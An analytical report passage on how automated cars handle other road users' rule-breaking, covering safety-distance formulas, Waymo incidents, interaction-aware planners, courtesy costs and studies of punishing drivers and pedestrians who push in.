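Using such a formula requires an assumption about how badly other people might behave. IEEE 2846, a standard published in April 2022 by a working group of the engineering association IEEE, lists assumptions about other road users that developers must at least consider. It covers "reasonably foreseeable" conduct, which slides on the nearly final draft defined as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence" (IEEE, 2022).

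The draft covered seven common situations, including following another vehicle, passing close beside one and approaching a junction with a blocked view. Several involve rule-breaking, such as a pedestrian crossing against the signal or a vehicle entering a junction on a red light. For each situation, the draft named the quantities a developer has to bound, such as a pedestrian's speed or a driver's response time.

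The slides give these bounds as symbols, without numbers. A companion review of 30 documents shows how widely the numbers could vary. One laboratory study put the maximum walking speed at 1.8 m/s, a study of jaywalkers at a junction recorded up to 4.6 m/s, and the highest figure for a running jaywalker was 12.4 m/s, roughly Usain Bolt's top speed. A car that assumed someone could run out at 12.4 m/s from behind every parked van would hardly move, but a designer who chooses 1.8 m/s has decided that the car need not plan for children who run.

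IEEE has since published guidance on choosing the values and updating them as a scene unfolds (IEEE, 2024), and an amendment, 2846a-2025, that covers additional scenarios and road users. The standard still does not cover errors of perception and prediction. It could have prompted Uber's engineers to plan for jaywalkers before the death in Tempe, but it would not have given them guidance on handling the unstable labels.

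Waymo's engineers have also asked what a good human driver would do. Waymo (2022) introduced NIEON, a simulated driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. The company simulates this driver in a dangerous situation and compares the result with that of its own software. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) presented a more elaborate version called ReD, for Reference Driver, developed with Delft University of Technology.

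*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a modelled driver that generates many paths another vehicle could take. It gives more weight to paths that respect traffic norms, because if it weighted every physically possible path equally, it would keep dodging cars in the next lane in case they swerved. Once the other vehicle breaks a norm, for instance by drifting across the centre line, the model no longer assumes that the vehicle will follow the norms. When accumulated evidence that the current plan is failing reaches a threshold, the driver chooses a new plan, which may involve braking, swerving or both.

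The researchers adjusted the model by hand to fit human behaviour in two kinds of conflict, a braking car ahead and an oncoming car that crosses into the driver's lane. They then tested it, without further adjustment, on a third, a car that turns into the driver's lane without yielding, and report that it closely reproduced what people did in driving simulators. This is good evidence that the model captures how people react to someone else's violation, but it doesn't show whether those reactions are careful enough to serve as a standard.

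### A driver runs a red light

Suppose the agent has a green light and is approaching a junction at 20 m/s, while a car on the side road approaches its red light at the same speed. With the cautious figures used above, that car may need up to 65 metres to stop. Beyond that distance, RSS lets the agent assume that the car will stop. If it comes closer without slowing, the situation becomes dangerous. The driver should be braking half a second later, at about 55 metres. If not, the agent must try to avoid the crash, provided that it doesn't cause another one. It has about 2.8 seconds before the other car arrives.

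Whether the agent should brake depends on how far it is from the other car's path. If it can brake at 8 m/s² after a half-second response, it needs 35 metres to stop, so it should brake if it is 50 metres away. At 30 metres, braking would leave it stopped in the other car's path, but if it kept going it would get across with a little under a second to spare. A rule of always braking for violators would therefore cause some of the crashes it was meant to prevent.

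The driver on the side road gains by running the light, and the agent lets it happen. A safety limit cannot remove that gain, because at the last moment the agent could withhold it only by risking a crash.

### A child runs out from behind a parked car

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car without passengers hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had got out of a queued car on the side away from the Waymo, then crossed quickly between that car and a large SUV stopped in front of it. She had minor injuries.

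Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reported that the car detected a child as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. In the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The slower impact is far less likely to injure a child badly.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that a careful human would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off and avoided the panic stop, or would have taken another route. The comparison could not test this because the simulated human starts from the speed and position that the Waymo had already reached, leaving only reactions from that point to be compared.

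A calculation from Waymo's figures supports Koopman. Over a fixed distance, steady braking takes a fixed amount off the square of a car's speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph took off 253 (17² − 6²), so a car that began the same braking at the same place at 15.9 mph or less would have stopped before reaching her. This is a rough estimate, because the figures are rounded and the girl was moving too. Still, slowing by one or two mph beforehand might have prevented the collision. The speed limit at the spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

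The car had other reasons to slow down. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened its investigation with an *ODI Resume* (2026) that mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" in those circumstances, which is a different question from whether it reacted faster than a human would have.

RSS has a rule for limited visibility, but the 2017 paper applies it leniently to pedestrians hidden behind parked vehicles, letting a car assume that they will not suddenly enter its path. Mobileye now explains the rule using the example of a crowded school drop-off zone, where it expects automated cars to be cautious. The two are compatible in theory, because designers may vary the assumed speed of a hidden person by place. They could set it high near schools and low beside a motorway, but the formula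 does not require this.

ReD could help close the gap. According to Waymo, it can model how a competent driver anticipates risks and so avoids entering a conflict, but all three tests by Schumann and colleagues involve conflicts that someone else suddenly creates. An obvious next test would be to rerun the Santa Monica collision with the modelled driver in control from the moment the car turned into the street.

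### Avoidable crashes and stalled cars

Critics suspected early on that RSS was designed to protect manufacturers from liability. Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, called this a misunderstanding. RSS requires a car to avoid a crash even when somebody else is at fault, and lets it break traffic laws to do so, for example by crossing a solid line. Shashua also wrote that Mobileye had checked RSS against 37 types of crash, which cover more than 99 percent of the six million crashes in a US government study, and had found none in which RSS assigned blame contrary to common sense.

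This answers only part of the objection. A model can assign blame correctly in every crash and still permit crashes that a more careful driver would avoid. The 2017 paper describes a pedestrian waiting at a red signal while a car approaches on green. The car may "drive at a normal speed, without worrying about the pedestrian". If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, it must still brake, but it is not responsible if it hits them.

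The paper's highway example is more troubling. The agent is following a car that swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, and the agent hits that vehicle. Under RSS, the agent is not responsible, because it was entitled to assume that the driver ahead would keep a safe distance from whatever was in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered making the agent leave enough room to stop, which takes 45 metres at 30 m/s with braking of 10 m/s². They rejected this as too defensive because highway drivers commonly keep much less. But 45 metres is only 1.5 seconds of travel at that speed, and adding half a second for the response would only bring the gap up to the two-second rule.

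RSS also forbids a car to avoid one crash by causing a milder one. Under a strict reading, a car could not scrape an empty parked car to avoid hitting a child. Shashua's reason was that severity is subjective and a car may miss something important, such as a baby in the back seat of the other vehicle. He said that Mobileye could add an exception if society wanted one, and that whoever started the chain of events would be responsible for all of it. There seems to be little reason for a car with good sensors to wait for that exception when it would hit only empty vehicles.

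In other cases, planning for the worst would stop the car. If a building hides the main road, the agent can never rule out a vehicle approaching too fast for it to pull out safely, so it would wait forever. RSS solves this by letting the agent assume a maximum speed for hidden vehicles. The same problem arises if the agent assumes the car in front can brake without limit. It then has to treat that car as if it were standing still, and the 40-metre gap in the earlier example grows to 65 metres.

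Even with moderate values, a crash may still be avoidable when the gap is below the minimum. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes the RSS distances as "intentionally conservative", which suits cars on public roads but hinders engineers who want to generate difficult test scenarios. The paper therefore calculates a second, shorter distance based on the limits of physics. The range between the two distances is useful to designers because it contains situations that are too risky to enter by choice but that a good driver could still escape.

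### Who should choose the numbers

The difference between 13 and 40 metres comes from a single assumption about brakes, and no proof can establish which value is right. Choosing a value means weighing the risk of a rare, serious crash against everyday delay, and the choice also affects people who never agreed to it, such as the drivers behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledged this trade-off and wanted regulators to set the values.

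As of January 2022, IEEE's working group could find only two such assumptions in regulation. A United Nations rule for automated lane keeping treats any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, and a German regulation lets an automated car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². In the example above, using the German figure instead of 8 m/s² would add 5 metres to either gap. The extra distance protects the agent if the car in front brakes harder, but it also gives drivers in the next lane more room to cut in.

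## Taking the right of way when others may not give it

A car that keeps to every safety limit may never get its turn. In a crowd, those limits may leave a planner no option except standing still. Roboticists met this problem among pedestrians well before robotaxis carried passengers. Their solution was to predict how people will react to the robot, and much of the research on assertive driving does the same.

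### Why cautious robots freeze

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described the "freezing robot" problem. Once a robot's surroundings become complex enough, its planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stays put.

Vague predictions are one cause. Suppose a robot half a metre wide is heading for a 3-metre gap between two people, and it can predict each person's speed only to within half a metre per second. Each person could move half a metre into the gap every second, so after 2.5 seconds only half a metre is certain to be free, which is just the robot's width. If the robot needs longer than that to reach the gap, a planner that requires certainty will treat the gap as closed, although the two people may not move at all.

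Trautman (2013) argued in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that a robot can freeze even if it knows each person's future path exactly, so more precise predictions, the aim of much of the research at the time, would not be enough to prevent freezing. If two people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, there is no room between their paths, so the planner sends it all the way around them. In a dense enough crowd, it can't go around either, so it freezes. During one trial in a cafeteria, a robot took such an evasive route that it ran into a wall.

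People get through such crowds because they make room for each other. Trautman therefore built a planner that predicts the paths of the people and the robot together, and favours combinations of paths in which everyone gives way a little. The robot then follows its own path from the favoured combination.

Trautman compared several planners in 488 runs through a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology during busy periods. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the joint planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that predicted each person separately behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Another, which mostly reacted to whatever was nearby, did not work above 0.55 people per square metre.

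This is good evidence that a robot should expect some cooperation at walking pace. It applies less directly to roads, where a wrong guess can do much more damage. Overhead cameras also tracked the diners in the experiment, whereas a car must rely on what it can see from its own position.

Google's car at the four-way stop in 2009 had much the same problem as the cafeteria robots, because the other drivers would probably have stopped only if the car had started to move.

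### Planning around the other driver's response

When a driver in heavy traffic starts to move over into the next lane, the driver behind in that lane often eases off. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, gave an automated car a way to plan for this. The car chooses the path *a* that maximises

*R*(*a*, *h*(*a*))

where *R* scores the outcome for the car, including its safety and progress, and *h*(*a*) is what the other driver will do if the car takes path *a*. A planner that treats people as moving obstacles uses the same prediction *h* whatever path it is considering.

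On a poster about the work, Sadigh and colleagues compared the two approaches in a lane change. The planner that treated the other driver as an obstacle merged behind them. The planner that modelled the other driver's reactions predicted that they would brake if the car moved over, so it merged ahead.

To predict *h*(*a*), the researchers assumed that the driver also picks the path that suits them best. They estimated what drivers care about from examples of their driving, using inverse reinforcement learning. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) describes the estimate as a weighted sum of features such as the distance to other cars and to the edges of the lane. The planner then solves a leader-follower game, in which the car moves first and the driver chooses the best response.

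This produced some manoeuvres that nobody had programmed. The car backed up slightly at an intersection to get the other driver to go first, and it blocked two lanes to move a driver into a third. Tests with people suggested that drivers responded as intended. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) also found that a car planning this way was more efficient than one that treated the other driver as a moving obstacle.

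The leader-follower assumption implies that the other driver knows what the car is about to do and will adapt. But a driver looking at a phone doesn't know, and one who has learned that robotaxis give way may be trying to lead too. Merging ahead of either could cause a crash, so the planner needs some idea of whether the other driver is paying attention and willing to yield.

### Estimating whether somebody will yield

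Suppose the agent is waiting at a junction and has the next turn, while another car approaches from the side. The designers know from past encounters that 10 percent of drivers there jump the queue. At 30 metres from the junction, 90 percent of queue-jumpers have not begun to slow down, nor have 20 percent of the other drivers, who brake late. In 1,000 encounters, the numbers would be as follows.

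| | Queue-jumpers | Other drivers | Proportion who are queue-jumpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Not slowing at 30 metres | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| Slowing at 30 metres | 10 | 720 | 1.4% |

A driver who is not slowing is therefore a queue-jumper with probability 90/270, or one third. This calculation applies Bayes' rule. For each type of driver, the agent multiplies its previous belief by the probability that this type would behave as observed, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

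If the agent gave up its turn whenever drivers had not slowed by the time they were 30 metres away, it would do so unnecessarily two times out of three, but if it ignored this warning, it would pull out in front of a queue-jumper one time in three.

Even this rough signal can change what the agent should do. In the version of chicken where a crash loses the agent 1,000 points, pushing on is worthwhile only if the probability that the other party will yield is above about 0.97. Assume that queue-jumpers never yield and everybody else does. Before the agent has observed anything, the probability is 0.90, so the agent should wait. If the driver is slowing, the probability rises to 0.986, which is high enough for the agent to go. If the driver is not slowing, it falls to 0.67.

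But a real crash can be far worse than losing 1,000 points, and then a 1.4 percent chance of meeting a queue-jumper is too high. The agent can avoid relying on a single guess if it moves in small steps and can stop after each one.

The answer also depends heavily on the initial 10 percent. At a junction where 30 percent of drivers jump the queue, the same failure to slow down would raise the probability to 66 percent. Designers need the figure for drivers facing a robotaxi. If people exploit machines on the road as they do in the American laboratory games, recordings of human drivers meeting each other would underestimate it.

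### Edging forward and watching

An agent may learn little from watching a driver who has nothing to react to. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, had a simulated car provoke a reaction instead. Besides the usual rewards for progress and avoiding collisions, the car's planner received one for reducing its uncertainty about whether the driver was attentive or distracted. At an intersection, this led the car to inch forward. Attentive drivers tended to slow down and let it through. If the driver seemed distracted, the car stopped and even backed up to make room.

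Eight people aged 21 to 26 tried this in a simple driving simulator. They concentrated on the road in some runs and played a phone game in others. On average across all runs, the planner estimated the probability that they were attentive as 0.66 when they were attentive and 0.34 when they were distracted. Its estimates were more accurate when it provoked reactions than when it only observed their driving.

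This was a small test, and averages like these leave much uncertain about any one driver. Sadigh and colleagues also warned that people may not like a car testing them, and that a defensive driver could become more aggressive in response. They left how a car could test people safely to later work.

At the junction in the example, a careful agent might creep forward at 1 m/s while the other car approaches at 10 m/s (22 mph). With a half-second response time and braking of 4 m/s², the agent can stop in about 0.6 metres. It can therefore creep to within a metre of the other car's path without entering it, and an attentive driver will see that it is about to go.

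The agent has to choose whether to go by the time the other car is 20 metres away. It must cover about 8 metres to get clear: the last metre before the other car's path, the 2-metre width of that path and its own length of 5 metres. This takes 2.4 seconds if it accelerates at 2 m/s². If the other driver has been braking gently since the 30-metre mark, they are now doing about 7 m/s and would take 2.8 seconds to arrive even if they stopped braking. The agent can then go, though a cautious designer might want more than 0.4 seconds to spare. If the driver has not slowed, they will arrive in 2 seconds, and the agent should stop where it is.

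### When assertiveness becomes a bluff

The agent could also pull out in front of the driver who has not slowed, and count on them to brake. This would usually work. An attentive driver who responds within half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 11 metres to stop, and has 20. But a driver who looks up from a phone and responds a second later than the attentive driver needs 21 metres. The agent may be unable to tell these two drivers apart when it decides.

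Pulling out before the other driver slows down is a bluff, because it is safe only if they brake. Going after they have slowed down is assertive, as this report uses the word, because the agent then needs them only not to speed up again. Some reliance of this kind is unavoidable.

A designer can test a manoeuvre by asking, at each stage, what would happen if the other person did not react. An agent creeping forward at a junction can stop. In a lane change, it can move back into its own lane, as the simulated car did when the driver seemed distracted. The escape has to remain available, but another car may pull up behind the agent and block it from reversing, or fill the space it has just left in its old lane.

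One test that Sadigh and colleagues tried does badly by this standard. On a simulated highway, the car braked slightly in front of a human driver to see whether they would respond. It braked less if they seemed distracted, but by then it had already shortened the gap that a distracted driver needs. This would be hard to justify on a real road as a way to check whether a driver is paying attention.

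### Charging the car for the trouble it causes

A car can keep an escape open and still be a nuisance. If its planner predicts that other drivers will brake to avoid a collision, the quickest safe path will often involve cutting them off. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, noted that automated cars had begun to go from too conservative to too aggressive as planners got better at using people's reactions. They proposed adding a courtesy term to the cost that the car tries to minimise:

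total cost = own cost + *λ* × max(0, *C* − *C*₀)

- *C* is the cost to the other driver if the car carries out its plan, including lost speed, discomfort and reduced safety.
- *C*₀ is what the other driver's cost would have been in a comparison case.
- *λ* is the weight that the designer gives to courtesy. At zero, the car is purely selfish.

The car receives a penalty for making the other driver worse off than in the comparison case, but no reward for making them better off. Sun and colleagues based this on the psychological finding that people give more weight to losses than to gains.

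In their simulations, a selfish car changed lanes close in front of another driver, who had to brake. As *λ* increased, the car left a larger gap. When the other driver was going a little faster, the courteous car merged behind instead. It also waited for an oncoming driver to pass before turning left, whereas the selfish car turned immediately and made the driver brake.

The comparison case can matter as much as *λ*. Sun and colleagues tried three cases, in which the car is absent, does everything it can to help the other driver, or carries on as it was. They tested these in a scene where the car is driving straight and the other driver wants to turn right into its path. Suppose going first saves the car 3 seconds and makes the other driver wait 4.

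If the comparison is an absent or a helpful car, the person would not have had to wait, so the courtesy penalty is 4*λ* and the car goes first only if *λ* is below 0.75. If the comparison is a car that carries on as before, the person would have had to wait anyway, so there is no penalty and the car goes first no matter how courteous it is. In the simulations, the courteous car likewise yielded under the first two comparisons and went first under the third.

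The first two comparisons are too generous to other drivers if those drivers may exploit the agent. Both count a queue-jumper's delay in full, even though the queue-jumper had no right to go first. The third avoids this when the agent is already moving and has priority, but it also wouldn't penalize an agent for barging through a junction where it should have given way. It might be better to compare the other driver's outcome with what they could expect if both parties respected the right of way. The agent would then be penalized for taking somebody else's turn but not for taking its own. Sun and colleagues did not test this comparison.

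The study also tested whether human drivers behave as if they were courteous. It used 100 of 153 recorded lane changes on Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California, to estimate what the drivers cared about, then tried to reproduce the other 53. When the model included a courtesy term, the simulated paths were closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind. So drivers in ordinary traffic seem to give some weight to the trouble they cause others, and a purely selfish planner would stand out.

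This doesn't mean that designers should copy the human value of *λ*. Sun and colleagues suggested a higher value, particularly when the car is empty, but acknowledged that the right one is hard to set. Their car was also courteous to only one person at a time. In one simulation, it backed up to block a third car so that the favoured driver could pass.

### Calming an aggressive follower

An agent also influences the driver behind it. Chari, Chen and colleagues (2023) simulated an automated car on a single-lane highway, with a steady car in front and an aggressive driver close behind, in *An Optimal Control Framework for Influencing Human Driving Behavior in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*. The automated car, which could adjust only its speed, tried to get the driver behind to keep a minimum distance, stay below a maximum speed and avoid abrupt acceleration and braking.

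The method treats each of these aims as a quantity *s* that should not be negative. For following distance, *s* is the actual gap minus the desired one. In its simplest form, the rule requires the rate of change of *s* plus a constant *k* times *s* to be at least zero. If the follower is 10 metres behind and the desired gap is 15, *s* is −5. With *k* set at 0.2 per second, the gap must at first grow by at least 1 m/s, and this minimum falls as the gap approaches 15 metres. The planner uses a model of the follower to work out how the car should change its own speed to achieve this.

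Chari and colleagues ran 100 one-minute simulated trials in which the automated car tried to influence the follower, and compared them with trials in which it drove normally. They measured the follower's average jerk (how abruptly its acceleration changes), which earlier research had linked to aggressive driving. Jerk was lower when the car tried to influence the follower, but the effect was small, about 0.24 standard deviations of the differences between paired trials. The reported p-value of less than 0.01 fits only a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.02.

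A bigger concern is that an equation controlled the following car. It always responded to the speed and distance of the car in front, and the planner had its parameters. A real tailgater may get angry or follow even more closely when the car ahead changes speed. The trials show that the method can work on a driver who behaves as the model predicts, but Chari and colleagues would need to test it with human drivers to find out whether it calms them down.

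### How Waymo made its cars "confidently assertive"

Waymo has applied some of these ideas, or at least their aims, to a whole fleet. Fortune reported in 2015 that Google was already designing its cars to creep at stop signs and pause less often, and that Urmson considered them "a little more cautious than they need to be". Yet years later the cars were still known for yielding to other drivers. Katherine Bindley, a Wall Street Journal reporter, recalled in WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* that if a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo would always let the other driver go.

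By June 2025, people in San Francisco had noticed that Waymos had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. SFist (2025) described a ride with William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco who had been following the cars' behaviour.

Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said in December 2025 that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). He said this was necessary to expand the service in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. Waymo has also said that it wants its cars to blend in and be more predictable, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*.

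Both reasons are plausible at a four-way stop. A car that gives up its turn delays everyone behind it, and the other drivers have to work out whether it will actually wait. Blending in may be less helpful to pedestrians, at least for a while. Pedestrians used to Waymos driving politely had to find out for themselves that the cars had changed.

Witnesses described a range of conduct to Bindley. Sophia Yen, a startup founder, followed two Waymos that changed lanes at the same time in a two-lane tunnel, and compared their driving to that of an aggressive New York taxi driver. At a four-way stop with several lanes, a Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. Police in San Bruno stopped another after it made a banned U-turn. Someone else had heard from a friend about a Waymo that rolled through a stop sign, although the company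 says its cars are designed to stop fully.

Only some of this is assertiveness in the sense of taking one's own turn. Bindley told NPR that a Waymo that reaches a stop first is now more likely to go first, which is how the right-of-way rule is meant to work. Setting off alongside a neighbouring car takes somebody else's turn, though it may not delay them much if they had to wait for the neighbouring car anyway. Failing to signal has no obvious benefit for anyone, and it makes a car harder to predict. Waymo told Bindley that it had not set out to make the cars bend rules, so some of these incidents may have been errors unrelated to the new style.

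Passengers seem to have benefited. Jennifer Jeffries, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos since May 2024, used to avoid them for trips downtown. One had left her stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it. She now found they got around as well as an Uber driver, perhaps better, although they sometimes passed other cars so closely that it alarmed her.

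Marc Schreiber was still in the crosswalk when a waiting Waymo began to accelerate, as soon as he had passed in front of it. "I was taken off guard," he told Bindley. He had liked the cars better when they followed the rules strictly.

The Waymo probably wasn't bluffing. Schreiber was already past its front, and a car that has only just started to roll can stop in less than a metre, so it could presumably have braked if he had turned back. But he couldn't have known that, and a courtesy term that counted only delays and collisions would have missed his fright. Waymo also has a commercial reason to listen to Jeffries, who can take an Uber if the ride is too slow, whereas Schreiber wasn't paying for the ride.

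These accounts show that people noticed a change, and Waymo confirmed that it was deliberate. They don't show how common each behaviour was, and Bindley's article doesn't compare how often the cars took their turn, startled pedestrians or held up traffic before and after the change. The article gives Waymo's figure of 91 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers have, but this is an overall safety record, so it can't show whether the more assertive driving made the cars safer or more dangerous.

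Later reports leave the same gap. In *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, Maxwell (2026) summarised a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, but did not link them to the change in style. A fair test would record the same crosswalks and junctions before and after a software update, count how often pedestrians stopped or stepped back, and measure how long the drivers behind each Waymo waited.

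## Discouraging people who repeatedly push in

An assertive car can show that it is about to take its turn, but to stay safe it has to stop if another driver pushes in anyway. The driver gains a few seconds, loses nothing and has no reason not to do it again. Designers could make pushing in less rewarding by having the car punish the driver on the spot or treat the driver differently next time. Laboratory evidence suggests that this can work. The case for it is much weaker on real roads, mainly because it would be hard for a car to punish only the driver who pushed in.

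### How later punishment can change behaviour now

The folk theorem in game theory shows that the threat of punishment in later rounds can sustain cooperation between players who would exploit each other if they met only once. Suppose a driver gains *g* by pushing in and loses *k* if the agent punishes them at the next meeting. If *s* is the probability that the two meet again and the agent punishes, the driver's expected loss exceeds the gain when *sk* > *g*. A punishment five times as large as the gain therefore deters a self-interested driver only if it follows more than a fifth of the time.

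Repeated meetings don't guarantee cooperation. Nay and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Predicting Human Cooperation*, noted that mutual defection is also an equilibrium in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so two players can get stuck exploiting each other.

An agent in traffic will sometimes mistake an error for an attempt to push in, so it should probably let some offences go. It can do this up to a point without making it worthwhile to push in. In a game where helping lowers a player's payoff by *c* and raises the other player's by *b*, somebody who refuses to help saves *c*. If their partner forgives them with probability *q*, they lose (1 − *q*)*b* on average. Refusing therefore leaves them worse off as long as *q* is below 1 − *c*/*b*. When *b* is three times *c*, the partner can forgive almost two thirds of refusals. In the simulations in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*,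 most of the cooperative strategies that evolved stayed within this limit. When players had only a limited memory of their payoffs, most forgave less than half the time, however valuable the help was.

Punishing somebody usually costs the punisher as well. Cooper, Lee and colleagues looked for the cheapest punishment that would still be severe enough, which they called a Stackelberg punishment. The agent chooses the policy *π* that maximises

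*V*ₐ(*π*, *M*(*π*)), provided that *V*ₒ(*π*, *M*(*π*)) ≤ *θ*

- *V*ₐ is the agent's expected payoff and *V*ₒ is the opponent's.
- *M*(*π*) is the opponent's best response to the agent's policy.
- *θ* is a cap on what the opponent can earn.

Without the cap, this is an ordinary leader-follower game, like the one Sadigh and colleagues used for planning. The cap ensures that the opponent does badly even with their best response. It also lets the designer choose how harsh to be, whereas the harshest punishment available might delay the opponent indefinitely.

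### The one-lane bridge

Cooper and colleagues tested this in an online game with participants from the United States. A human-controlled car and a self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and the closer car had the right of way. Each participant played 20 rounds and started closer in half of them. They earned 13 cents per round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took to cross.

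For the 18 people in the control group, the self-driving car was always cautious. If it had the right of way but the person drove onto the bridge anyway, it backed off. For the other 37, the car behaved the same way until the person bullied it by forcing it off the bridge or blocking it until time ran out. In the next round, it punished them by taking the bridge first and blocking them for 18 seconds, which limited their reward to 2 cents. It became cautious again once they respected the right of way. The car also sounded its horn while the person was bullying it and throughout the punishment round.

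The researchers computed the punishment using a simplified version of the game, in which crossing first earned the human about 12 cents and crossing second about 10. Bullying therefore gained the human 2 cents and cost them 8 to 10 cents in the next round. Somebody who cared only about the money should have stopped bullying once they understood this.

About 15 percent of participants never bullied the car. Of those who did so at least once, all 16 in the control group did it again, compared with 17 of the 31 who faced punishment (p = 0.0016). This is a large effect, but more than half of the punished participants reoffended. Most of them stopped after a few rounds, so some may have needed more than one punishment to understand what was happening. One participant wrote that bullying had seemed an easy way to make extra money until the car went "agonizingly slow" in the next round.

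Only 32 percent of the control group described their own driving as fair, compared with 73 percent of the group that faced punishment. The car's driving was called fair by 91 percent of the control group and 85 percent of the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. So punishment did not obviously make the car seem like a bully. The percentages warrant some caution because no whole number of people out of 18 comes to 32 or 91 percent. The survey seems to have covered a different set of participants from the main analysis.

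The experiment also can't show how much of the effect came from the horn, because every punished participant was both honked at and delayed. Survey answers suggested that the delay mattered most, but Cooper and colleagues found informally that without the horn, people did not understand why the car was behaving that way. Adding one group that got only the horn and another that got only the delay would have separated the two effects. If the horn alone had worked nearly as well, there would be little reason to block anybody.

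The punishing car took the bridge even when the human had started closer, so it broke the right-of-way rule it was trying to enforce. On a screen, this affected one person, who could see why the car was doing it. A driver who came across the same scene on a real bridge would see only a robotaxi that had barged in and then refused to move.

### Why a harmless car might never get through

The car on the bridge punished people one round later. Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, asked what a car could do within a single encounter. In their model, sequential chicken, a car and a pedestrian approach the same point along paths divided into squares. On each turn, both choose to advance one square or two. Slowing down loses time, but arriving together is far worse for both. They can signal their intentions only by moving.

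Fox and colleagues solved the game by working backwards from its end. Each position is a small game of chicken whose payoffs are the values of the positions that could come next. If both players are equally far from the crossing point, each should slow down at random, with a probability that rises towards one half as they get closer. Once only one of them slows, the tie is broken and the other goes first. The researchers found that optimal play must include a small chance that neither slows in time.

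The earlier crosswalk calculation helps explain why. If pushing in saves the pedestrian 3 seconds, it is no longer worthwhile when the car refuses to yield at least as often as the table shows.

| How bad the penalty is for the pedestrian | How often the car must impose it |
|---|---|
| As bad as losing 1,000,000 seconds (a collision) | 3 times in a million |
| As bad as losing 60 seconds | 5% |
| As bad as losing 10 seconds | 23% |
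| As bad as losing 3 seconds | 50% |

*Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) concluded that a car that never imposes any penalty would make no progress in a busy area if all pedestrians behaved optimally. Millard-Ball made the related point that a good way to win the game of chicken is to be a sociopath who would rather die than swerve, which an automated car can't be.

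Real pedestrians are much less relentless than this. *Evaluating pedestrian interaction preferences with a game theoretic autonomous vehicle* (Camara, Dickinson and Fox, 2021) mentions trials of automated minibuses in European cities that stopped whenever anybody stepped in front of them. After a few days, some people seemed to have learned this and began stepping out on purpose, but it happened only about once every three hours. That is annoying for passengers but far from enough to bring the minibuses to a standstill. The problem would be worse on a crowded street where everyone is in a hurry.

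No designer could accept the collision in the table's first row, even at a rate of three in a million. Camara and Fox warned that if programmers deliberately allowed fatal collisions, the law might treat this as premeditated killing, so they looked for smaller penalties that a car could impose more often. They discussed spraying water at people who block the car, honking to embarrass them, showing their picture on a video billboard and coming uncomfortably close to them.

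Camara and Fox have worked most on closeness. A car 2 metres wide that travels at 5 m/s, responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 4 metres to stop. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s takes 1.4 seconds to cross the car's width, and the car covers 7 metres in that time. If the car is between 4 and 7 metres away when the pedestrian steps out, only the car can prevent a collision. Camara and Fox call this range the trust zone, and link it to the distance at which people start to feel uneasy about strangers. A car could make pushing in unpleasant by continuing into this zone before it brakes.

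Causing this discomfort is risky because the pedestrian's safety really does depend on the car's brakes and sensors. If the car misjudges the distance or the pedestrian trips, a small penalty becomes a collision. The car may also frighten the wrong person. Marc Schreiber, the pedestrian startled when a Waymo began to roll behind him, had only used a crosswalk.

### Tests with people on foot

In the virtual-reality study by Camara, Dickinson and Fox, people wearing headsets crossed a road as a car approached. The sequential chicken model controlled the car, which could slow down but never stop.

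| Experiment | Participants | Car's speed, fast and slow | Crossed before the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 11 | 30 and 15 km/h | 6 of 55 (11%) |
| Road, with adjustments to the car's behaviour | 9 | 30 and 15 km/h | 12 of 130 (9%) |
| Park path, smaller vehicle | 6 | Slowed to 4 km/h | 30 of 88 (34%) |

Most people waited, and many slowed down well before they should have according to the model. Camara and colleagues attributed the bolder crossing in the park to the vehicle's lower slow speed, which is plausible, although the vehicle and the surroundings had also changed. In all three experiments, the best fit assigned a large negative value to a collision and zero value to saved time. The data therefore show that participants cared about little besides avoiding a collision, but not how many seconds avoiding one was worth to them.

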